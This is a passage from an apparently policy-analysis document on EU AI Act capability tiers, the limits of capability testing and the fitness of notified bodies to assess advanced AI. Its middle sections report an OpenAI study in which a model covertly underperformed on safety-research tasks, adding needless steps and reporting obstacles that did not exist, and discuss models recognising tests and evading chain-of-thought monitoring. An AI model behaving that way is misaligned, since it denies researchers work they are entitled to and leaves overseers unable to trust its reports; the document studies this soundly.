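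Article 43(4) also provides that, when a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A conventional CV ranker that adjusts its scores each week based on recruiters' feedback would fit this rule well, because its provider could state what may change, by how much, and which test would stop the adjustment.

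In most updates to an assistant, the model's supplier trains a new model to replace the old one, rather than having the model learn from each conversation. The rule on learning systems doesn't clearly cover this, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes foreseen and planned changes in general, so a provider could argue that it had planned the replacement. The guidelines that the AI Office is preparing on substantial modification could settle whether such planning is enough for the exclusion to apply.

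A credible plan for the assistant might work as follows, though this is an illustration and not a legal model. The provider keeps the screening page and its fixed prompt. Before each model replacement, it runs the original tests on a fresh sample of CVs, with the same thresholds and separate results for each group. It switches only if the new model passes, and it keeps the old one available for a month in case recruiters report problems. Its agreement with the supplier guarantees advance notice of replacements and access to both versions.

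Such a plan lets an assessor judge the method for approving updates without having seen the future models. A plan stating only that the provider "may use improved models" wouldn't work, since it describes no particular change and sets no limit. Even a careful plan covers only the failures that the original tests checked for. A new model might be able to search the web for details of applicants' private lives, which the old one couldn't do, and still pass every test because none of them checks for this.

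## What capability tests can establish

An assessor of the office assistant wants to know how often it fails at a job its provider described, but placing it in a capability tier requires estimating the most it could do for a determined user, including things its provider never advertised. That estimate will often be too low, because no assessor can try everything such a user might try.

### From a definition to a result

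In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyber attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. The work involved five steps, which a test for a legal tier would also need.

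1. Define the capability. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test. The two institutes looked at turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and at attacking a company network from start to finish after gaining initial access.
2. Choose tasks. For the first ability they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For the second they used a simulated network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours.
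3. Elicit. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network, with up to 100 million tokens each. They switched off the safeguards on the American models in the comparison, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.
4. Score. ExploitBench gives credit for milestones, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the last milestone, which the strongest models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the network it got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once.
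5. Infer real-world ability. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They went no further because the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path for the attacker to find.

These results would not show whether Kimi K3 belongs in the top tier of the earlier hypothetical scale, which is for models that can break into well-defended networks without human help, because nobody tested it on such a network.

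### Why a score is a lower bound

A system's capability level on a task is its highest success rate over all the ways people could use it. A test finds the highest rate among the ways the testers tried, which can only be equal or lower. If the system succeeds, the testers know it can do the task, but if it fails, they may only have missed the right way to ask.

A test score can be too high if the model saw the answers in training or a careless grader passed bad work. Testers can reduce these errors with fresh tasks and better grading. Underestimates are harder to eliminate because nobody has a complete list of the ways to use a model.

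GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the test method can affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models in unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% through the standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. A harness is the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's harness changed two settings to match real use more closely and that the changes did not target this benchmark. If a tier began at 80%, those two settings would determine whether the model reached it.

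Test scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. An attacker can usually try again, so the second figure is often more relevant for dangerous abilities.

Placing a system in too low a tier is a more serious mistake than placing it in too high a tier. A provider whose system is placed too high loses time and money, but it has good reason to complain and offer more evidence. A system placed too low gets a lighter check, so nobody looks for the ability that the first test missed. Its provider gains nothing by reporting the mistake, which may go unnoticed until there is an attack.

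### When every model passes, or none does

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

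A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a fixed threshold, but it can't justify placing the model in a higher tier, since two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems. Cyber tests have saturated even faster. In the government report on Kimi K3, the strongest models gained full control on only about half of the tasks. About six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

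Tests can also be too hard to be useful. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations, at the end of 2025. Some models have since begun to succeed, but while all scored zero, the test could not show which model was closest to succeeding or how soon it might. A regulator would therefore need tests of graded difficulty, with harder ones ready before models reach top scores on the current ones.

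### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model has seen test tasks or their solutions in training. ExploitBench uses software flaws found since 2024, and people often publish descriptions of such flaws and how to exploit them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
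| New flaws, June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Contamination probably explains part of the drop, but the table can't show how much. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI describes the second row in terms of full control of the program, whereas ExploitBench also gives credit for steps towards it. A threshold of 50% would put GPT-6 Astra in the higher tier on one test and the lower tier on the other. But during the second test the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorised.

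Epoch AI checks for contamination more directly, because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has only 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch keeps the other 20 private. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of those and 55% of the private ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI has and 42% of the private ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of contamination, but with so few problems the check would detect only a large effect.

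Contamination has already undermined SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. OpenAI found that it had flawed tests and had leaked into training data, and recommends a replacement. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding a benchmark's result if measured contamination reaches 0.40 and recording the ability as not assessed. For assigning a legal tier, this is safer than subtracting a guessed amount from the score, provided that the authority doesn't treat "not assessed" as "low".

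### Abilities reduced in training

A developer can also lower a score by making the model less capable. Before Moonshot published the weights (the trained parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material related to cyber attacks from the training text. It also removed such material from the environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

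Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version without this treatment, on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The untreated version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor had scored 33%. The treatment therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left the new model far more capable than the old one.

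If a tier started at 85%, the removal would have moved the model into the tier below. That would be fair if the ability had gone, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on cyber material again, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much work it would take to restore the lost points. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which suggests that such training can raise the score a great deal. A law would have to specify whether it grades a model as released or after the further training that a capable user could give it. For open-weight models, grading after further training is closer to what an attacker could do.

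### The same work presented differently

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it was adding needless steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI investigated and published the results as "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026).

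The study used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI then scored the work against criteria that the model could not see. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the criteria in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

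OpenAI removed groups of runs in turn to see what explained the difference.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A tester who set aside only the open refusals would have missed most of the problem. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitoring did not flag the underperformance in most of the sessions where staff had noticed it. Instructing the model to be careful widened the performance gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release.

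The size of the effect matters more than its cause when assigning a capability tier. Tasks about weapons or break-ins may raise similar doubts in a model, although this experiment did not cover them. Testers could present each task in several ways and use the highest score. They would need to repeat the comparison for every new model, because the gap was almost zero early in GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning and grew as training continued.

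### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly worse on some biology tests, though slightly better overall on the most demanding ones. Mowshowitz worries that it may have deliberately underperformed. The drop could equally be due to chance or a side effect of training, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

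Testers look for signs that a model recognizes a test partly in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has published examples in which a model with an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would check its work. Such remarks are useful evidence when they appear, but their absence now proves less. The newsletter Transformer reports an experiment in which researchers told models to answer a question while writing about something else, and only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. OpenAI accepts that models of this class could evade its monitoring of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, but adds that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

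A low score from a model that shows clear signs of recognition is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that doesn't, though none of this shows that recognition has made a leading model's capability score too low, or by how much. Evidence from ordinary use can help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by OpenAI staff had revealed failures in a long-running model that tests before release had not captured. The company paused access and turned those failures into new tests.

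### From a benchmark to the laboratory

Even an accurate score may not predict what people can do with a model. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether such models would help novices with practical work of the kind needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

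The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone for up to eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

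Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An assessor would have been wrong to infer from the benchmarks that these models would turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

The trial leaves open whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced success or more than doubled it. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short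 of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial also didn't include experts, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

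Trials like this are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. If a regulator waited for such a trial before assigning a tier, the provider would often have replaced the model by the time the results came out. These trials are better suited to checking, every year or two, whether the quicker tests still predict real-world outcomes.

### What a legal threshold would need

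The rules discussed here are illustrations, and any threshold would need an error margin. The government testers gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin than other models' because it rested on only 41 tasks. By the formula used earlier for failure rates, zero successes in 41 independent tasks would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 7%.

Outsiders can't calculate a test's margin of error without knowing the number of tasks. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra left out this number for an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed some of the model's published scores after launch, including a coding result that rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Even a change that small could decide the tier if the score were near a legal threshold. A provider would therefore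 have to register one result, with the model version, settings and number of attempts.

The margin also means that the rules must assign the burden of proof. Suppose the higher tier is for systems that can solve at least half of a large family of tasks, and the test uses a random sample of those tasks. If the standard of proof is 95% confidence, the score that puts a system in the higher tier depends on who has the burden.

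| Tasks in the test | If the authority must prove the system is above the line | If the provider must prove it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 27 or more solved (66%) | 15 or more solved (37%) |
| 400 | 217 or more solved (54%) | 184 or more solved (46%) |

With 41 tasks, the tier of any system that solves between 15 and 26 depends only on who bears the burden of proof. The strongest models in July 2026, which gained full control on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, would have been in that range. A larger test narrows the range, so a provider that has to prove its case benefits from paying for more tasks. These margins account only for chance in which tasks are sampled, not for weak elicitation or other errors that lower a score, so the line should be set below the level of ability that worries legislators.

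Each tier needs several tests. If three tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time, and success on any one of them puts a system in the higher tier, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If all three fail because the same team used the same poor harness, the figure stays at 20%, so the tests should have different weaknesses. For cyber attacks, an authority could combine tests on recent software flaws, a long attack on a simulated network, and a week in which experts use the model on realistic targets. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless system 10% of the time, at least one of three independent tests will flag it 27% of the time, so providers would need a way to have a result reviewed.

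Averaging scores across fields could hide a dangerous capability, because a poor result in biology could offset a strong one in hacking. Raza and colleagues recommend reporting each dimension separately and, where a decision needs a single figure, fixing the weights before anyone sees the scores. A capability tier could be based on the highest result in any dangerous field.

Results also need an expiry date. Kimi K3 and its successor came out about three months apart, and in that time the score on Moonshot's test rose from 33% to 81%, so an annual test would have been too slow. A new version should trigger retesting, and so should a new tool or harness that lets users do more with an unchanged model. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, since outsiders may discover better ways of using a model that its provider hasn't changed. This would not be new to EU product law, because Modules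 B and H1 already oblige notified bodies to follow the state of the art in this way.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the provider when test results are unclear. The provider knows the model best and can pay for better tests. If the authority had the burden, weak tests would favour the provider, which would have little reason to improve them. The AI Act already puts the burden on the provider when a general-purpose model passes the compute threshold. Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model's weights are public because, as The Indian Express notes, the developer is less able to restrict access or update safeguards.

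The main objection is that nobody can prove that an ability is absent. If the law required such proof, every provider would fail and every system would end up in the top tier. The law could instead require the provider to show that a skilled team had tried and failed to bring out the ability, with safeguards off, a set budget, fresh tasks and an agreed list of methods. The system would then be placed in the lower tier until the expiry date. A small program that can only score CVs would not need this testing, because its design already rules out the abilities in question.

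## Notified bodies and their fitness to assess advanced AI

If the law required a provider to show that a skilled team had tried and failed to bring out a dangerous ability, someone would have to judge the team's skill and effort. EU product law usually gives such judgements to notified bodies, many of which are private testing and certification companies. Their current job under the AI Act is narrower, because they check a system only against the essential requirements. A body that does this job well could therefore still be unprepared for the work that capability tiers would add.

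### Accreditation, designation and notification

Accreditation is a judgement about technical competence. Each member state has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that checks applicants against standards for assessors and monitors those it accredits. According to *KI-Zertifizierung*, a German trade article, these bodies also review one another through their network, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA).

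Article 28 of the AI Act requires each member state to have a notifying authority, which decides whether an applicant meets the Act's requirements for designation as a notified body. The authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on an application must not be the ones who examined the applicant.

Notification is the official announcement of that decision to the Commission and the other member states, which can object. *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act. The Commission lists these bodies in NANDO, a public database.

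Under Article 29 (SpringLex, 2024), a body can become notified without accreditation if it submits other documents to prove that it meets the requirements. The Commission and the other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. If doubts about a body arise later, the Commission can investigate and, if the member state fails to act, can itself suspend or withdraw the designation.

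### Independence and competence

DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024), a copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists the main requirements for notified bodies as independence, competence, no conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity. Article 31 turns these into rules.

A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. For example, a firm that helped write a provider's technical documentation couldn't then assess it. The body must also have enough permanent staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and computing.

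For the most advanced systems, the requirements for expertise and independence are hard to meet together. Many of the people who know how to get the most out of a leading model work for its developer or a competitor, and the independence rules exclude both. A notified body could hire a specialist firm for the difficult tests, but Article 33 requires the provider's agreement to any subcontracting, so a provider could refuse a firm it considered too demanding. The notified body also remains responsible for the work, and Article 31 requires it to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work.

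Article 31 doesn't specify what level of cybersecurity is suitable for a notified body, and the Act doesn't link the required level to what the assessed system can do. This matters little when the body holds only the paperwork for a system that ranks CVs. But if it used its last-resort power to examine the parameters of a leading model, anyone who stole them from the body could run the model without its safeguards.

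### Why accreditors prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065

Accreditors use different standards for different kinds of assessor. Jacobs and colleagues explain which standards EA recommends for the relevant AI Act procedures.

| Standard | Kind of assessor | Where EA prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Three procedures in the laws on pressure equipment, boats and lifts |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Module H in several product laws, with extra requirements on product knowledge |
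| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | None of the procedures they discuss |
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, services and processes | Annex VII and most modules in the product laws |

EA's preferences are not binding, but neither the EU nor the member states had chosen a standard for Annex VII when Jacobs and colleagues wrote. EA prefers 17065 because Annex VII combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the technical documentation, which counts as product certification. A body accredited only under 17021-1 would know how to judge a provider's procedures but not the AI system itself. An inspection body could judge the AI system but isn't qualified to assess a quality management system.

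Autischer and colleagues make the same distinction for providers. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers the organisation but does not establish that any particular system complies with the Act.

For Module H, EA also requires auditors to be able to make professional judgements about the product. Jacobs and colleagues consider this sufficient, but that may be optimistic for advanced AI. The notified body must also run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing, and exposing a language model's failures is harder than knowing what a product should do.

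Even ISO/IEC 17065 is a standard about certifiers, covering matters such as impartiality, staff competence and the separation of the person who evaluates a product from the person who decides on the certificate. It contains no method for testing AI, so the accreditor has to work out what competence means for each field. This work was unfinished in mid-2026. *KI-Zertifizierung* reports that the detailed requirements for bodies that assess AI were still in preparation, and the Commission's 2025 omnibus proposal lists planned guidelines on the bodies' competences and designation.

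### Codes for products and technologies

A notified body may assess only the kinds of system that its designation covers. Annex XIV, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, defines this scope with 22 codes.

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each law in Annex I, Section A |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
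| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Other machine learning, with separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
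| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The 14 AIP and AIB codes describe the product or use, and the eight AIH codes describe the technology, so there are 112 possible pairs. A body that assesses toys with a built-in chatbot would need the toy code and AIH 0301.

None of the codes refers to capability. AIH 0301 covers both a small language model that makes up bedtime stories in a teddy bear and a leading model that can find unknown flaws in software. A body could show competence on the first and receive a code that also covers the second. Article 31 still requires staff with relevant experience, so a careful authority could ask what the body intends to assess, but the code would not record the answer.

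The codes also leave some doubt about which code applies to agents. AIH 0401 is for technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", yet most current agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 covers. One authority might require both codes for such an agent while another accepted AIH 0301 alone. The difference would matter because testing a system that sends emails and changes files takes different skills from testing one that only writes text.

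The Commission can add, remove or move codes by delegated act in light of technical progress. For example, it might try to create a code for systems that can complete a day's software work without help, and reserve it for bodies with the staff and secure facilities to test them. The Act allows the Commission to add a "type of AI system", and it is uncertain whether a level of ability counts as one. Such a code would restrict who may carry out a third-party assessment but would not make one compulsory.

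### How far the AI Office's role reaches

Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it inadequately.

This procedure applies to systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as the leading developers do with their assistants. But a system has to meet several conditions, and few will meet them all, so it probably won't work as a special procedure for the most powerful AI.

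The AI Office must have exclusive supervision of the system, which it has when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the underlying general-purpose model. The Act excludes from this supervision AI related to the regulated products in Annex I, AI for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice, and some systems provided by law enforcement and border authorities or financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, and the exclusions do not apply to those systems.

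Article 43 must also require a third-party assessment. The table shows how both conditions apply to systems that a leading developer might build on its own model and sell outside such a platform.

| System | Does the AI Office supervise it? | Is a third-party assessment required? | Does Article 75(1e) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with no high-risk purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Tool for hiring or marking exams | Yes | No | No |
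| Control system for a power grid | No | No | No |
| Research assistant for judges | No | No | No |
| AI component of a medical device | No | Usually | No |
| Biometric system, such as emotion recognition | Yes | Yes, unless standards or common specifications allow self-assessment | Yes, if a third-party assessment is required |

Apart from unusual cases on large platforms, only biometric systems remain. Their number could fall further once standards or common specifications make self-assessment possible.

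The Commission's draft guidelines on classification interpret intended purpose broadly, so a leading assistant that accepts voice and video could count as an emotion recognition system unless its provider clearly excluded that use. The reach of Article 75(1e) may therefore depend mostly on what providers write in their usage policies.

If a developer sold the police a system for identifying faces, Article 43 would make a public authority act as the notified body, while Article 75(1e) appears to send the developer to the Commission. The amended text doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

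### The route for an emotion-recognition assistant

Suppose a company that trains its own leading model sells an assistant for customer helplines. The assistant infers from callers' voices whether they are angry or distressed, and suggests what the employee should say.

The use must be legal before it can be assessed. According to Legal 500, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with limited exceptions. The assistant may analyse the customer on a call, but the company couldn't sell it to rate the employee's mood.

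Because a voice is biometric data, the assistant counts as an emotion recognition system under Annex III, point 1, and is high-risk. A tool that judged a customer's mood only from typed messages would not count. The only harmonised standard in the Official Journal concerns quality management, so the company can't yet use the self-assessment option and must follow Annex VII. The company developed both the model and the assistant, so it applies to the Commission for the assessment.

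The Commission then needs a notified body that holds codes AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and AIH 0301, for systems based on general-purpose models. A body that has tested conventional voice-analysis software for years might hold AIH 0202, for signals and audio, but that code expressly excludes general-purpose systems. If the assistant can also issue refunds or change a customer's contract, the Commission might want a body that also holds AIH 0401.

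The notified body would check, for example, whether the assistant mistakes a regional accent for anger and whether employees can overrule it. As with a recruitment tool, the body would have no particular reason to look for dangerous abilities in the underlying model. If the company removed the emotion recognition, the assistant would no longer need a notified body, although its model would be just as capable.

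A competitor could license the same model and build an almost identical assistant with the same capabilities. Unless that assistant formed part of a very large platform, a national authority would supervise it, and the competitor would choose its own notified body. Both providers would follow Annex VII, but only one would have to go through the Commission.

### How many bodies are ready

No organisation had a formal designation under the AI Act in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, although the rules on notification had applied since August 2025. Team-NB later forecast that designation might begin in early 2027, which suggests that the bodies for medical devices, at least, were still waiting for designation in the summer of 2026.

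DEKRA, a German testing and certification group, has completed an earlier step, accreditation. In March 2026, it announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, which correspond to the three AIB codes (DEKRA, 2026). The press release describes DEKRA as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of these systems, but accreditation alone doesn't give it that authority under the Act. The announcement predates Annex XIV, so it doesn't establish whether DEKRA would qualify for AIH 0301, the code the helpline assistant needs.

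Some governments are also late in naming their AI Act authorities. Sixteen member states had missed the August 2025 deadline, according to a November 2026 summary of a Politico article on the Russian news site 72news.ru (*Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026). Six of them had chosen no authorities, and ten had made only preliminary decisions. The summary doesn't distinguish notifying authorities from those that supervise the market, but a country without a notifying authority can't designate notified bodies. Germany avoids some of this work because authorities already responsible for notified bodies under a product law will take on the same task under the AI Act, unless the government or legislature decides otherwise, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

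The 2026 omnibus is meant to speed up designation. Bodies can reuse documents from their existing designations, and those that work under several product laws need to apply only once under the AI Act. They can also combine this application with one under a product law if that law provides for a joint procedure.

Existing notified bodies can use the shortcut for assessing AI in products only if their current notification checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, conflicts of interest, professional competence and qualified staff. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago probably didn't ask whether the staff understood machine learning, so some bodies may need another check. The four paragraphs don't include the requirement for suitable cybersecurity.

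This shortcut may expire six months before any manufacturer has to use it. According to recital 18, the power to assess lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end at almost the same time as the deadline for applying for an AI Act designation, 28 January 2028. The essential requirements for AI in products don't apply until 2 August 2028. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue until the authority decides. This seems the better reading, because a recital cannot override an article, but the text leaves room for dispute.

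Biometric systems have no such shortcut. If no body with the right codes has been designated by 2 December 2027, the Commission will have nobody to entrust with assessing the helpline assistant, and the company will not be able to launch it lawfully until a suitable body is available.

Experience with medical devices suggests how long assessments could take. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a company press release, reports that 51 active bodies have an estimated 15,000 or more applications waiting. It cites a Commission survey in which 71% of bodies said that a product certificate takes more than 13 months. It attributes most of that time to rounds of questions and answers, since reviewing the documentation may take only six to ten weeks of work. The company sells software to shorten these assessments, so it benefits from drawing attention to delays.

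If an AI assessment took 13 months, a developer releasing models at the same interval as Kimi K3 and its successor would have released about four new versions before the certificate arrived. The EU's maximum times for medical device assessments become binding in February 2027, but a similar deadline for AI would not give notified bodies staff who can test a leading model.

### When the provider pays its assessor

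Under the ordinary Annex VII route, the provider chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the EU for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A strict body may lose customers to a lenient one. The rule against applying to two bodies at once doesn't stop a provider from picking the one that seems most likely to approve its system.

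*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a related problem mathematically. An AI vendor decides how much outsiders can inspect and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Its customer decides how closely to monitor the system, and the regulator can punish the vendor only if there is evidence. In the model, the vendor allows exactly as much inspection as its customer's purchasing rules demand, and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

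| Setting in their worked example | Effort to reduce harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching vendors is hard, no independent audit | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, with independent audit | 0.60 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson chose their model's inputs for illustration, so the numbers are not estimates of real harm. They also assume that the vendor can't influence an independent audit. The model therefore explains why independent evidence is valuable, but it does not test whether an assessor remains independent when the vendor pays.

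The best-known failure of a notified body concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had approved PIP's quality system under a procedure similar to Module H. French inspectors discovered the fraud at the factory in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

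A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt* (2017). TÜV Rheinland had visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but had never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

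TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, and the *Schmitt* judgment supports part of this defence. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The case shows that an assessor who relies on announced visits and the manufacturer's own documents can miss a deliberate fraud for a decade, regardless of who pays the assessor. It does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP was a paying customer.

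The EU's reforms dealt mainly with that weakness and left the payment arrangement in place. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in examining medical notified bodies before designation. The Medical Devices Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, including tests of sampled products. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

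The AI Act's own procedure includes none of these safeguards. Annex VII does not require unannounced audits, and Article 31 has no rule on rotating auditors. National authorities examine applicants without a joint team, although other countries can object afterwards. The medical rules still protect an AI system in a medical device, but not the helpline assistant.

Notified bodies can make a reasonable case that payment by the provider need not corrupt them. They depend on their reputation with many customers and could lose their accreditation or designation if they sold certificates. The testing and certification group DEKRA expected revenue of €4.3 billion in 2024, so the fee for one AI assessment would hardly matter to the group. The fee could matter a great deal to a small AI department within it, especially if only a few leading developers needed the department's services. Public funding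 would remove this pressure but make taxpayers pay for companies' access to the market.

Article 75(1e) offers a partial solution, since the Commission entrusts the work to the body and can withdraw that work. The provider still pays the body directly but has less opportunity to reward leniency with repeat business. The same arrangement could cover other high-risk systems, though it would help only if the Commission had several competent bodies to choose from.

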